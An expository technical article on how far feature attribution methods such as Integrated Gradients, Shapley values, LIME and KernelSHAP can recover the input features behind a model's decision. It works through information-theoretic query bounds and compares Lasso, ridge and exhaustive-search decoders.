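# Limits on recovering the input features behind a model's decision in high-dimensional data

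## What it means to recover the features behind a decision

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a patch of a photograph, a word, a column in a loan application) contributed to it. People want these scores as evidence. A radiologist may want to know whether a model's diagnosis came from the lung or from a watermark in the corner of the X-ray. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal to take those reasons from attribution scores.

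All of this assumes that the scores identify the features that were behind the decision. Whether they can depends partly on how many features the input has, which may be fifty or fifty thousand. It also depends on what "behind the decision" means, and the phrase has more than one reasonable definition.

### One photograph at three resolutions

A feature is one unit of the input that gets a score. The analyst picks the units, which need not be the individual numbers that the model takes in. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) mentions super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), windows of a time series and groups of columns in a table as examples.

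Suppose a network labels a 224 by 224 pixel photograph "dog". An analyst could cut the photograph into 50 segments of about 1,000 pixels each, cut it into 1,000 segments of about 50 pixels each, or score all 50,176 pixels one by one. This choice changes only the resolution, d, which is the number of segments or pixels scored.

The units of an explanation limit what it can express, whatever the method. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image segments accounts for that label, because the tone is in all of them.

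To learn what a segment contributed, the usual move is to take it away and look at the output again. A network needs a value in every position, though, so taking away means overwriting with a baseline value b, such as black, grey or the average of the neighbouring pixels. A mask z is a list of d ones and zeros that records which features to keep. The network then receives

x(z) = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ b,

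where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. One evaluation of the network on such an input is a query, and T stands for the number of queries the analyst can afford. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods that rest on some version of this removal. None of them can try more than a sliver of the possibilities. At 50 segments there are about 10¹⁵ masks, at 1,000 segments about 10³⁰¹, and at pixel level the count itself has over 15,000 digits.

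The choice of baseline changes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. Against the baseline (1, 0), the same method gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 1, because only x₂ differs between baseline and input. Both results are correct for their own baselines. Some analysts average over many replacement values from the data instead of fixing one. They must then choose whether to draw those values independently of the remaining features or conditionally on them, as Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) explain in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*.

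### Five ways to compute a score

For a linear model, f(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, attribution is easy because feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the feature's baseline value. The common attribution methods extend this formula to nonlinear models in different ways.

The gradient method scores each feature by the slope of the output at the input itself:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Scoring a feature by the slope of the output fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the only feature in the model gets a score of zero.

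Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(b), a property that goes by the name of completeness.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when the mask keeps only the features in the set S. Then

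φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering, so φᵢ is the average change in output from switching feature i on, over all the orders in which one could switch the features on. With a single baseline these scores are complete too, yet they can part company with Integrated Gradients. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues get 1 and 0 from their own method and 1/2 each from the Shapley value. They concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

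LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, draws random masks, queries the model on each and fits a linear function of the mask to the answers. It looks for the scores that minimise

Σ π(z) · ( v(z) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ )² + Ω(φ),

where v(z) is the model's answer to mask z, the weight π(z) is larger for masks close to the original input, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. In practice LIME selects a fixed number of features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the survivors by least squares.

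KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is the same regression without the penalty and with the weights

π(z) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ).

Here |z| is the number of features the mask keeps, and C(d, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. Fitting the regression to all 2ᵈ masks gives the exact Shapley values, while fitting it to a sample of them gives an estimate.

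LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so they also work on a model behind a remote service. The gradient and Integrated Gradients need derivatives. Other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the output score back through the network's layers using its internal activations. A gradient call provides much more information than a query, returning d numbers instead of one. Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, whereas following a single ordering for the Shapley value takes about d queries, or 50 for the coarse segmentation and 50,176 for the pixels. Unlike relevance propagation, query-only methods are guaranteed to give the same scores for two networks that compute the same function, however different the networks are inside.

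### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ or x₂ is on, regardless of a third feature, x₃. All three are on, and the baseline for each is off. Which features are responsible for this output?

One natural way to define the features behind a decision is as those whose change would alter the output. Changing one feature at a time identifies none here. Switching off x₁ leaves the output at 1 because x₂ is still on, and switching off only x₂ or only x₃ also leaves it at 1. The smallest set whose change can alter the output is {x₁, x₂}, and *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls a minimal set of this kind a contrastive explanation. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a softer test due to Chockler and Halpern. It gives each feature a degree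 of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must be changed before the output depends on that feature. For x₁ and x₂, k is 1, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

Another goal is to find the smallest set of features that is enough to guarantee the output. Fixing x₁ at 1 makes the output 1 whatever the other features are, so {x₁} is sufficient, and so is {x₂}. These are the two smallest sufficient sets, and they have no feature in common. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) recounts that, for images, Dabkowski and Gal describe the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. A common relaxation only requires the decision to stay the same with some stated probability, and the result then depends heavily on that threshold. If the free features are equally likely to be on or off, the output is 1 three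 times out of four with nothing fixed, so the empty set is sufficient at a threshold of 75 per cent.

The Shapley values are 1/2 for x₁, 1/2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. Switching x₁ on raises the output only if x₂ is still off, which happens in half of all orderings.

The remaining definition is the support of a local linear surrogate, meaning the features with non-zero coefficients in a linear function like the one LIME fits. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) aim to recover this set in *The Query Channel*. If all eight masks are weighted equally, the best fit to the example is 1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2. This fit is off by 1/4 on every mask, but its support, {x₁, x₂}, looks right. As the weight shifts towards masks close to the original input, the coefficients shrink towards zero, because the output doesn't change when at most one feature is off. A slight penalty then removes both features from the support. The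 same definition can therefore yield both features or none, depending on how much weight the nearby masks get.

Shapley values and sufficient subsets are related. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) interprets a feature's Shapley value as the average amount by which the feature raises the sufficiency of a random set of other features. This average can still mislead about which sets are sufficient. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient subset. It points to relevant features with Shapley values of zero and irrelevant features with non-zero values, and concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. That conclusion seems too strong. It follows if explanations are judged by sufficient subsets, but a user who wants average contributions has no particular reason to judge them that way.

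Urbaniak and colleagues describe a case that several of the answers handle badly. A bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and is refused. Judged by inputs and outputs alone, the bank refuses anyone who has bad credit or is not a man. Changing either fact alone would not get Alice the loan, and an attribution tool gives the two about equal weight. Yet she was plainly refused because of her gender, since nobody looked at her credit. We can reach that conclusion by following the causal steps inside the bank's procedure while holding fixed that Alice never failed a credit check. No number of queries would reveal it, because the two features are interchangeable in their effect on the output.

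### Counting in bits

The difficulty of identifying the features behind a decision depends on how many candidates there are. Information theory measures the uncertainty before any query as entropy, in bits. If exactly one of four features matters and each is equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so identifying the feature takes the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers.

Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the model outputs 1 if the feature that matters is on and 0 otherwise. A mask that keeps two of the four features splits the candidates in half, so the answer supplies 1 bit and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A mask that keeps only one feature supplies 0.81 bits, because a 1 would identify the feature but the answer is 0 three times out of four. If noise flips one answer in ten, the two-feature mask supplies only 0.53 bits.

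For a support S of k features out of d, with all choices equally likely, the support entropy is

H(S) = log₂ C(d, k).

With k = 10, the number of super-pixels that Ribeiro and colleagues highlighted in their image examples, the support entropy is about 33 bits at 50 segments, 78 bits at 1,000 segments and 134 bits at 50,176 pixels. The growth is modest because k stays fixed, so the highlighted area shrinks from a fifth of the image at 50 segments to a tiny fraction at 50,176 pixels. If k grows to keep the area at a fifth, the figures become 33, 717 and roughly 36,200 bits. These figures assume that every set of k segments or pixels is equally plausible, which is not true for photographs. If T queries supply less information in total than the support entropy, no method can reliably identify the support from the answers.

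### What counts as success

Suppose ten of fifty segments matter, and a method gives its ten highest scores to nine of them and one irrelevant segment. Exact support recovery requires naming every relevant feature and no others, so by that standard the method fails and does no better than a random guess. Measured by partial overlap, it scores nine out of ten. A ranking measure may give an even higher score. If the irrelevant segment ranks tenth and the missed one eleventh, the method correctly orders 399 of the 400 pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant segment. Correlation with a reference map that assigns 1 to relevant segments and 0 to the rest is 0.875 if the method's top ten are marked in the same way.

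The difference between these criteria is easy to overlook. Karakaya and Ercetin prove their limits for exact recovery, but in their photograph example they score the recovered map by its correlation with a map of the face. An analyst who cannot recover the exact support may still get a map that covers most of the right area, which is enough for some purposes.

All these criteria need a known answer to compare with. Without one, people check whether the scores fit the model's behaviour, and the checks can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show that each of three common checks can disagree with another about which of two explanations is better. Sufficiency measures how well the chosen features alone preserve the output, comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without them, and infidelity measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output. In the OR model, the usual rule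 of keeping the k highest-scoring features gives the explanation {x₁} when k = 1 and the tie is broken in favour of x₁. This explanation is perfect on sufficiency, because x₁ alone keeps the output at 1, but it fails on comprehensiveness, because x₂ still keeps the output at 1 when x₁ is removed.

### Three sources of failure

An attribution can fail to recover the features behind a decision because the queries provided too little information. More queries or a coarser segmentation will help in that case, but a faster computer won't.

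Recovery can also fail because the computation is too large. Exact Shapley values take 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical ceiling at around 20 features. At a million evaluations per second, the photograph in 50 segments would take about 36 years. Having the model's complete description does not automatically help. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) formalizes one such task: given the model, an input and a number, decide whether changing at most that many features could alter the output. The given information determines the answer, but finding it still requires a search, and the difficulty of that search depends on the model. For ensembles of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

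The answer may also not be unique, in which case neither more queries nor more computing power will produce a single right answer. The two sufficient subsets of the OR model are a mild case. A worse one arises if we replace OR with AND, so that the model outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both on. Switching x₁ on now raises the output only if x₂ is already on, which again happens in half of all orderings, so the Shapley values are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But switching off x₁ alone brings the output down to 0 under AND and changes nothing under OR. Someone who had only the exact Shapley values could not tell which would happen. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends well beyond toy models.

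## How many queries recovery requires

Suppose a remote service returns only a label, "dog" or "not dog". Each query has two possible answers, so T queries have 2ᵀ possible sequences of answers. A decoder has nothing else to go on and names one support per sequence, so it can name at most 2ᵀ different supports. With r possible values per answer the limit is rᵀ. To be right whichever of the C(d, k) supports is the true one, the analyst therefore needs

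T ≥ log₂ C(d, k) / log₂ r.

The numerator is the support entropy, and the denominator is the most bits one answer can hold. The bound still applies even if the analyst picks each mask after seeing the earlier answers.

For ten relevant segments, the bound is 34 label queries at 50 segments, 78 at 1,000 segments and 135 at pixel level. Exact recovery is very unlikely even slightly below the bound. With 70 queries instead of 78, the chance of identifying the correct support among 1,000 segments is below 0.5% if all supports are equally likely.

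If a service returns a 32-bit number, the bound falls to 2, 3 and 5 queries. Five queries will probably not be enough to explain a photograph, because the bound counts every value the answer could take, and the model may use very few of them. For example, if ten relevant features each add the same amount to the output, the answer depends only on how many of them the mask kept. It can then take only 11 values, however many digits the service prints, and the bound at 1,000 segments goes back up to 23 queries.

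The counting bound is nearly attainable in at least one setting, group testing. A laboratory pools samples from many people and learns only whether the pool contains at least one infected sample, so each test is a query to an OR model. *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2015) proves that about k log₂(d/k) random tests, all fixed in advance, are enough when k grows no faster than the cube root of d. This is the leading term of the counting bound, log₂ C(d, k), so choosing tests adaptively cannot save much. If noise flips one answer in ten, the number of tests needed nearly doubles, because each answer then provides at most 0.53 bits.

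However, the random masks have to suit the model. If the model is an OR of ten segments out of 1,000 and the masks keep each segment with probability one half, the model outputs 1 for 1,023 of every 1,024 queries on average. Each answer then supplies about 0.011 bits, so the analyst needs about 7,000 queries instead of 78. Masks that keep only one segment in 15 would make both answers about equally likely.

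### Noise and the information in one answer

Most of the theory concerns a linear model with noise:

Y = z·Φ + ε.

Here Φ is a list of d coefficients, of which k are non-zero, and z·Φ is the sum of the coefficients of the features that the mask keeps. The noise ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For a given mask z, one answer supplies at most

½ log₂( 1 + Var(z·Φ)/σ² )

bits about Φ, where the variance expresses how uncertain the sum is before the query. The formula holds with equality if that uncertainty is itself Gaussian. Otherwise it is an upper limit, because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with the same variance. A sum whose standard deviation is ten times that of the noise gives 3.3 bits, and cutting the noise to a tenth adds another 3.3.

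Fano's inequality turns a shortage of bits into a probability of error. After T answers, the remaining uncertainty about the support is H(S) − I, where I is the information the answers supplied about it. Now suppose a decoder errs with probability P. Someone who knows the decoder's guess could learn the true support from one further bit, which tells whether the guess was wrong, plus at most log₂ C(d, k) bits in the cases where it was. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + P log₂ C(d, k), and rearranging gives

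P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ C(d, k).

With ten relevant segments among 1,000 and answers that supply 40 bits in total, Fano's inequality gives an error probability of at least 47 per cent. The true error probability can be much higher. For example, forty label queries supply at most 40 bits, and by the counting bound they succeed with probability below one in 200 billion. Information theorists call Fano's result a weak converse because it shows only that the error probability cannot tend to zero. A strong converse shows that it tends to one.

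### The weakest feature sets the price

Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, worked out how many measurements are needed to recover the features in a noisy linear model. His decoder tries every set of k features, fits the coefficients by least squares and keeps the set with the smallest squared error. Finding ten features out of 1,000 takes about 10²³ fits, so the decoder is useful only as a benchmark for what can be recovered from the data.

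Let m be the size of the smallest non-zero coefficient, measured in units of σ. Wainwright proved that exhaustive search recovers the support, with an error probability that tends to zero, if

T > c₁ · max{ k log(d/k), log(d − k)/m² }

and (T − k)m² grows without bound. He also proved that no decoder can do so if

T < c₂ · log(d/k)/m².

The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d, k or T, but their values are unspecified, so we can use the conditions to see how the required number of queries grows, but not to calculate it for a particular photograph.

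The small coefficients matter because a wrong support that misses only a weak feature predicts almost the same answers as the true support, so telling the two apart takes many queries. A wrong support that misses j of the relevant features must include j irrelevant ones in their place, and there are C(k, j) · C(d − k, j) such supports. In the running example, only 9,900 wrong supports miss exactly one feature, a tiny share of the total. For the impossibility result, Wainwright made recovery easier by giving the decoder the information that every non-zero coefficient equals m, then used a version of Fano's inequality to show that recovery still fails.

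Wainwright's measurement vectors have Gaussian entries, but masks contain only zeros and ones. *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* (Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran, 2008) extends the necessary conditions to any independent entries with mean zero and variance one, including random signs. Adding one to each random sign and halving the result gives a mask that keeps each feature with probability one half, so the conditions also apply to these masks if the coefficients are halved.

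They start from the obvious estimate, the support entropy divided by the capacity of a Gaussian channel with the same total signal power, which they call "loose in general". To get a better one, they give the decoder all the coefficients and every relevant feature except the weakest. The decoder then has to find one feature among d − k + 1 candidates, using only the signal from the weakest coefficient.

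The two estimates can differ greatly. Suppose nine of the ten relevant segments have coefficients ten times the noise, and the tenth has a coefficient one fifth of the noise. Dividing entropy by capacity suggests 20 queries. But finding the last segment takes about 10 bits, and each answer supplies at most 0.007 bits. By the condition of Wang and colleagues, the error cannot vanish with fewer than roughly 1,250 queries.

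Recovery requires 1,250 queries partly because the standard is exact support recovery, which treats a segment whose contribution is a fifth the size of the noise as being as important as each of the other nine.

Wang and colleagues also studied measurement vectors in which most entries are zero. If each vector includes many relevant features on average, the zeros don't change how the required number of measurements grows. If the average falls towards zero quickly enough, that number rises sharply, because most measurements include no relevant features. This matters for KernelSHAP, which at 1,000 segments places half of its total weight on masks that keep or drop at most 23 segments. If ten segments are relevant, a mask that keeps 23 includes 0.23 of them on average. Analysts who draw masks in proportion to these weights therefore use many of their queries on poorly chosen masks, at least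 if the aim is to find a sparse support rather than Shapley values.

### Attribution as communication

Karakaya and Ercetin apply this theory to LIME and KernelSHAP. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the unknown explanation as a message. Each masked evaluation is one use of a noisy channel, and the regression that produces the attribution is the decoder at the receiving end. The rate at which the channel must deliver the message is the explanation rate,

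R = H(S)/T bits per query.

They define the capacity C as the largest value of I(Φ; Y | Z), the average information that one answer gives about the coefficients, over all distributions of the masks Z. Two theorems mirror the classical results on communication. According to the strong converse, if R > C, every decoder errs with probability at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, even if the masks are chosen adaptively. In the achievability theorem, they claim that for the linear model with Gaussian noise and random masks, the error of an exhaustive search tends to zero if R < C.

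For sparse explanations the strong converse leads to the requirement

T > k log₂(d/k) / C,

and for dense ones, where the analyst wants all d coefficients in a range from −B to B to within a precision δ, to

T > d log₂(B/δ) / C.

At 3.3 bits per query, recovering ten relevant segments among 1,000 requires about 20 queries, while recovering all 1,000 coefficients at B/δ = 100 requires about 2,000. According to Karakaya and Ercetin, this difference is why LIME can succeed where KernelSHAP's regression lacks information.

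The two requirements belong to different questions, which makes them harder to compare directly. Naming ten segments needs fewer bits than measuring 1,000 coefficients, whichever regression the analyst runs. C may also differ between the two cases. If all 1,000 coefficients are about equally uncertain, the variance of their sum grows with d, so each answer carries more bits. The requirement grows in proportion to d only if the output stays within a fixed range, as a classifier's probability does but an unbounded score may not.

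Researchers had treated support recovery as a channel-coding problem before 2026. Wang and colleagues used the same rate, up to the base of the logarithm, in 2008. Karakaya and Ercetin add the application to masking-based explanations and the claim of a sharp boundary at R = C. That claim deserves scrutiny because their paper uses the boundary to declare some explanations impossible for any method.

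### Gaps in the strong converse

The strong converse describes what happens as T tends to infinity. For one photograph divided into 1,000 segments, H(S) stays at 78 bits as T grows, so the rate eventually falls below any positive capacity. To keep the rate above capacity, d or k has to grow with T, and if k is fixed, d must grow exponentially. With ten relevant features and a rate of 4 bits per query, d would be about five trillion at 100 queries. The masks also get longer as d grows, which changes the channel, although the constant A is supposed to depend only on the channel. An analyst with a fixed photograph and a fixed query budget needs a bound that holds for finite T, such as the counting bound or Fano's inequality.

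The proof also has an error in the step meant to show that T queries supply at most TC bits. In Lemma 1, Karakaya and Ercetin split the information from each query into a part from the choice of mask and a part from the answer, then drop the mask part because it cannot be negative. Dropping a non-negative term can only lower the sum, so this does not give the upper limit they need on the whole sum. Their formal set-up also lets the choice of mask depend on the true explanation. An explainer that already knew the support could use it as the mask, and a decoder that sees the masks would then need no answers.

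The lemma needs the extra assumption that the masks depend on the explanation only through earlier answers, which makes the dropped term exactly zero. Every practical method satisfies this assumption because real explainers have no access to the support in advance.

Even under this assumption, the capacity bound may fail for adaptive masks. Capacity C is defined for masks drawn independently of the explanation. An adaptive explainer uses early answers to choose later masks, so its later queries may supply more than C bits each. The counting bound still holds, because an answer with r possible values supplies at most log₂ r bits.

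The most serious gap is that the Gaussian formula sets no finite limit for real networks, which are usually deterministic. The same mask gives the same output every time, so σ = 0. Karakaya and Ercetin get a finite capacity by treating the network's departure from a linear function as Gaussian noise, and they describe the result as a worst-case lower bound on capacity. A lower bound is a safe basis for showing that recovery is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires an upper bound.

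The departure from linearity is a fixed function of the mask. If a decoder has built-in information about that function's form, for instance that only neighbouring segments interact, it can use the part of the output that a linear decoder would treat as noise. For an arbitrary deterministic network, the counting bound is the only universal limit discussed here, and it rules out very little when each answer has 32 bits. Stronger claims of impossibility require assumptions about which functions the network might compute.

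### Twelve features, two of which matter

One of the paper's experiments is small enough to check by hand. Two of twelve features matter, their coefficients are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ = 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs, so the support entropy is 6.04 bits. A mask that keeps six features keeps one relevant feature on average, so the variance of z·Φ is 1 and each answer supplies at most ½ log₂ 101, or about 3.3 bits. Two queries would supply up to 6.7 bits, apparently enough to identify the pair.

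An exhaustive search needs at least three queries. With only two (T = 2), it fits two coefficients to two answers, and the fit is perfect for any two features that each appear in at least one mask but not in exactly the same masks. With random half-full masks, an average of about 25 of the 66 pairs meet this condition. These pairs all have zero squared error, so the search cannot use it to choose between them.

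The counting bound is stronger and shows that guaranteed recovery takes at least four queries, even if the answers are noiseless and the decoder is given both coefficients. Under these conditions, each answer can take at most four values, because the mask keeps neither relevant feature, one of them, the other, or both. Three answers therefore have at most 64 possible sequences, fewer than the 66 possible feature pairs.

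If the analyst fixes the masks in advance, three queries succeed much less often than 64 times out of 66. Three masks can treat a feature in only eight different ways, so at least two of the twelve features must be treated identically, and the answers cannot distinguish them. Even with the best choice of masks, the probability of success is at most 48 per cent with three queries and 15 per cent with two.

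Two queries looked sufficient because I(Φ; Y | Z) includes information about the sizes of the coefficients as well as about which ones are non-zero. When the mask keeps all twelve features, the answer is the sum of the two non-zero coefficients plus noise, which gives ½ log₂ 201, or 3.83 bits, of information about Φ. No other mask gives as much, so 3.83 bits is the capacity by Karakaya and Ercetin's definition. But this answer gives no information about which features matter, because the sum has the same distribution for every pair of features. The condition H(S) ≤ I(Φ; Y | Z), taken over all T queries, is therefore necessary for recovery but not sufficient.

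Karakaya and Ercetin estimate the total information by simulation and report that it passes 6.04 bits near T = k log(d/k), close to where exhaustive search begins to succeed. With logarithms to base 2, this expression gives 5.2 queries, but their own requirement also divides by the capacity, which would give 1.4. The experiment is compatible with a transition at around five queries, but it does not confirm the formula.

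### A budget for every subset

A correct threshold has to make sure that each relevant feature gets through. Jin, Kim and Rao (2010), in *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals*, compare the relevant features to k people transmitting at once to one receiver. Each coefficient is the strength of one transmission, and a strong sender can use up much of the total capacity while a weak one remains inaudible. When k is fixed and d is large, the number of measurements required is

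T ≈ log d / c, where c = min over U of (1/(2|U|)) log( 1 + a² Σ φⱼ²/σ² ).

The minimum is over every non-empty subset U of the support, and the sum is over the features in U. The average squared entry of the measurement vectors is at most a². If U is the whole support, the expression amounts to dividing entropy by total capacity. If U contains only the weakest feature, the result may be far smaller, as in the example where the number of queries rose from 20 to 1,250.

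The achievability theorem of Karakaya and Ercetin therefore cannot be right in general. With sufficiently unequal coefficients, R can be below C while log d / T is above Jin and colleagues' c, and recovery then fails. Karakaya and Ercetin's proof outline adds up the probabilities that each wrong support scores higher than the true one. These probabilities depend on how much the answers would differ between the two supports, and the outline does not relate the smallest such difference to C.

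Scarlett and Cevher generalise the subset condition to a wide range of models, including OR models and models that return only a sign. For every ℓ from 1 to k, they suppose that the decoder already knows all but ℓ of the relevant features. The T answers must carry enough information to pick the missing ℓ out of the remaining candidates. In several cases, the error probability tends to zero when T is above the resulting threshold and to one when T is below it. The strong converse is therefore well founded in these cases, for random masks fixed in advance and a decoder that knows k and the form of the model.

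They handle unknown coefficient sizes separately. When those sizes are random, the error probability approaches the probability of drawing coefficients too weak for the given T. In the twelve-feature experiment, about 15 per cent of draws give at least one relevant feature a coefficient smaller than the noise. The success rate should therefore approach 100 per cent slowly rather than jump at one value of T.

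Scarlett and Cevher also calculate how many more measurements are needed when a linear model returns only a sign, as it would if a service reported which side of a threshold the score fell on. If k is fixed and noise dominates the signal, the sign alone requires about 1.57 times as many measurements as the full number. The gap is larger when the noise is low and a fixed share of the features matters, because the requirement then grows at least as fast as d√(log d) for the sign, compared with d for the full number.

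Accepting a few errors does not always save much either. In group testing with k much smaller than d, allowing a tenth of the support to be wrong saves at most about a tenth of the tests. The saving may be larger when relevant features are common. *Approximate Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Reeves and Gastpar, 2010) covers the case where a fixed share of all features matters. For a photograph in which a fifth of the 50,176 pixels are relevant, its formula gives about 36,200 bits for the exact set. Allowing up to a tenth of the relevant pixels to be missing and up to a tenth of the listed pixels to be wrong reduces this to about 24,700 bits.

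Even so, they prove that if T/d and the signal-to-noise ratio stay fixed as d grows, even the best possible decoder gets a constant fraction of the support wrong. Reducing that fraction to D requires T/d to grow at least in proportion to log(1/D), even when every relevant coefficient has at least some fixed size. An analyst who maps a large region pixel by pixel, using noisy answers and a number of queries proportional to the number of pixels, should therefore expect even the best decoder to get some fraction of the pixels wrong.

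## What the decoder and its regularisation change

The limits on T assume the best possible decoder, which for the linear model usually means exhaustive search. In practice people fit a regression to the masks and answers. A regression runs quickly, but it can fail on data from which exhaustive search would recover the support. Its result also depends on which explanations its penalty favours.

### Three decoders for the same answers

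Exhaustive search minimises the squared error

Σₜ (Yₜ − zₜ·Φ)²

over every list Φ with exactly k non-zero coefficients. If the noise is Gaussian, the answers become less probable as this error grows, so the winning set is also the maximum-likelihood one. With five relevant segments among 1,000, the search takes about three months at a million fits per second.

Least squares minimises the same error with no restriction on Φ. It takes about Td² multiplications. When d and T are both 1,000, that is a billion, which a laptop does in well under a second.

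Lasso adds a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients and minimises

(1/2T) Σₜ (Yₜ − zₜ·Φ)² + λ Σᵢ |Φᵢ|.

The analyst chooses λ. Every local minimum of this problem is a global minimum, and standard software solves it by adjusting one coefficient at a time, using about Td multiplications per pass. Ridge regression instead uses the penalty (λ/2) Σᵢ Φᵢ² and takes about as much computation as least squares.

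Lasso sets small coefficients to zero, while ridge only shrinks them. Suppose the mask columns are uncorrelated and scaled to have a mean square of one, and least squares gives coefficients of 3, 0.4 and −0.2. With λ = 0.5, Lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by 0.5, or to exactly zero if it is smaller than that, which gives 2.5, 0 and 0. Ridge divides each by 1.5, which gives 2, 0.27 and −0.13. Lasso's nonzero coefficients therefore give the support directly, whereas with ridge or least squares the analyst has to decide how many of the largest coefficients to keep.

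### Where the Lasso threshold comes from

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many measurements Lasso needs when their entries are independent standard Gaussians. The threshold is

T = 2k ln(d − k) + k + 1.

The probability that Lasso finds exactly the right support tends to one above this threshold, given a suitable λ and coefficients that are not too small, and tends to zero below it for any λ. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, the leading term is 69 and the whole formula gives 75.

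The threshold comes from a contest between the penalty and chance. Lasso leaves an irrelevant feature out if the feature's correlation with the unexplained part of the answers is at most λ. Some part always remains unexplained, because the penalty shrinks the k relevant coefficients below their true values. Each irrelevant feature correlates with that remainder by accident, and the accidental correlation has a variance of about

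λ²k/(T − k − 1) + σ²(T − k)/T².

The largest of d − k such chance correlations is about √(2 ln(d − k)) standard deviations. The formula follows from setting the noise term to zero and requiring this maximum to stay below λ.

Lasso's shrinkage creates the first term, which remains when σ = 0, so noise does not set the threshold. Exhaustive search applies no shrinkage. With noiseless Gaussian measurements, it needs only six to find five features, because a wrong set of five has zero probability of fitting all six measurements exactly.

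The theorem is asymptotic and assumes that k grows too, so 75 is only a guide. In Wainwright's simulations with d = 128, 256 and 512, the success rate rose from near zero around the predicted number, and more steeply at larger d. Even one tiny false coefficient counts as failure, so an analyst who already knows k may succeed with fewer queries by keeping only the k largest coefficients.

Lasso's advantage depends on k being small. If 200 of the 1,000 segments matter, the formula gives 2,875 measurements, far more than the 1,000 at which least squares first has a unique solution. In the later paper on exhaustive search, Wainwright compared the two decoders as d grows. When k is a vanishing share of d and the smallest coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, Lasso typically needs only a constant factor more measurements than the optimum. When k is a fixed share of d, exhaustive search needs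 a number of measurements proportional to d, provided the coefficients are not too weak. Lasso needs a number that grows like d log d.

### Fewer queries than features

With fewer than d queries, infinitely many coefficient lists fit the answers perfectly, and least squares gives no basis for choosing among them. A few queries beyond d don't help much. With T Gaussian queries, each coefficient has an error variance of σ²/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in one answer. At d = 1,000 and T = 1,002, the standard error of each coefficient is therefore σ, as large as the noise in one answer. Reducing it to σ/10 takes 1,101 queries.

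Ridge regression can find the support with fewer than d queries, even though its solution is dense. Suppose we fit a ridge regression with a very small penalty to 75 noiseless Gaussian measurements of 1,000 features, where five features have a true coefficient of 1 and the rest have 0. The estimates for the five relevant features average about 0.075, while the other 995 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.019. The five largest estimates typically include about four of the right features and one wrong one. With 200 measurements, exact recovery is almost certain.

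Measuring every coefficient therefore takes d queries, but ranking them can take far fewer. However, ridge needs the relevant coefficients to be similar in size. If one of the five equals 10 instead of 1, the scatter grows about fivefold, and at 200 measurements the four weaker features can no longer be distinguished from it.

### The query-channel experiments

In their twelve-feature experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin ran exhaustive search, Lasso and least squares on the same simulated answers. They kept the two largest coefficients from each regression and counted how often the pair was exactly right. Exhaustive search went from failure to success over a narrow range of T, the number of queries. Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. There is therefore a range of T where the answers are sufficient to identify the pair but Lasso still often gets it wrong. They show this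 range on a graph but don't give its width.

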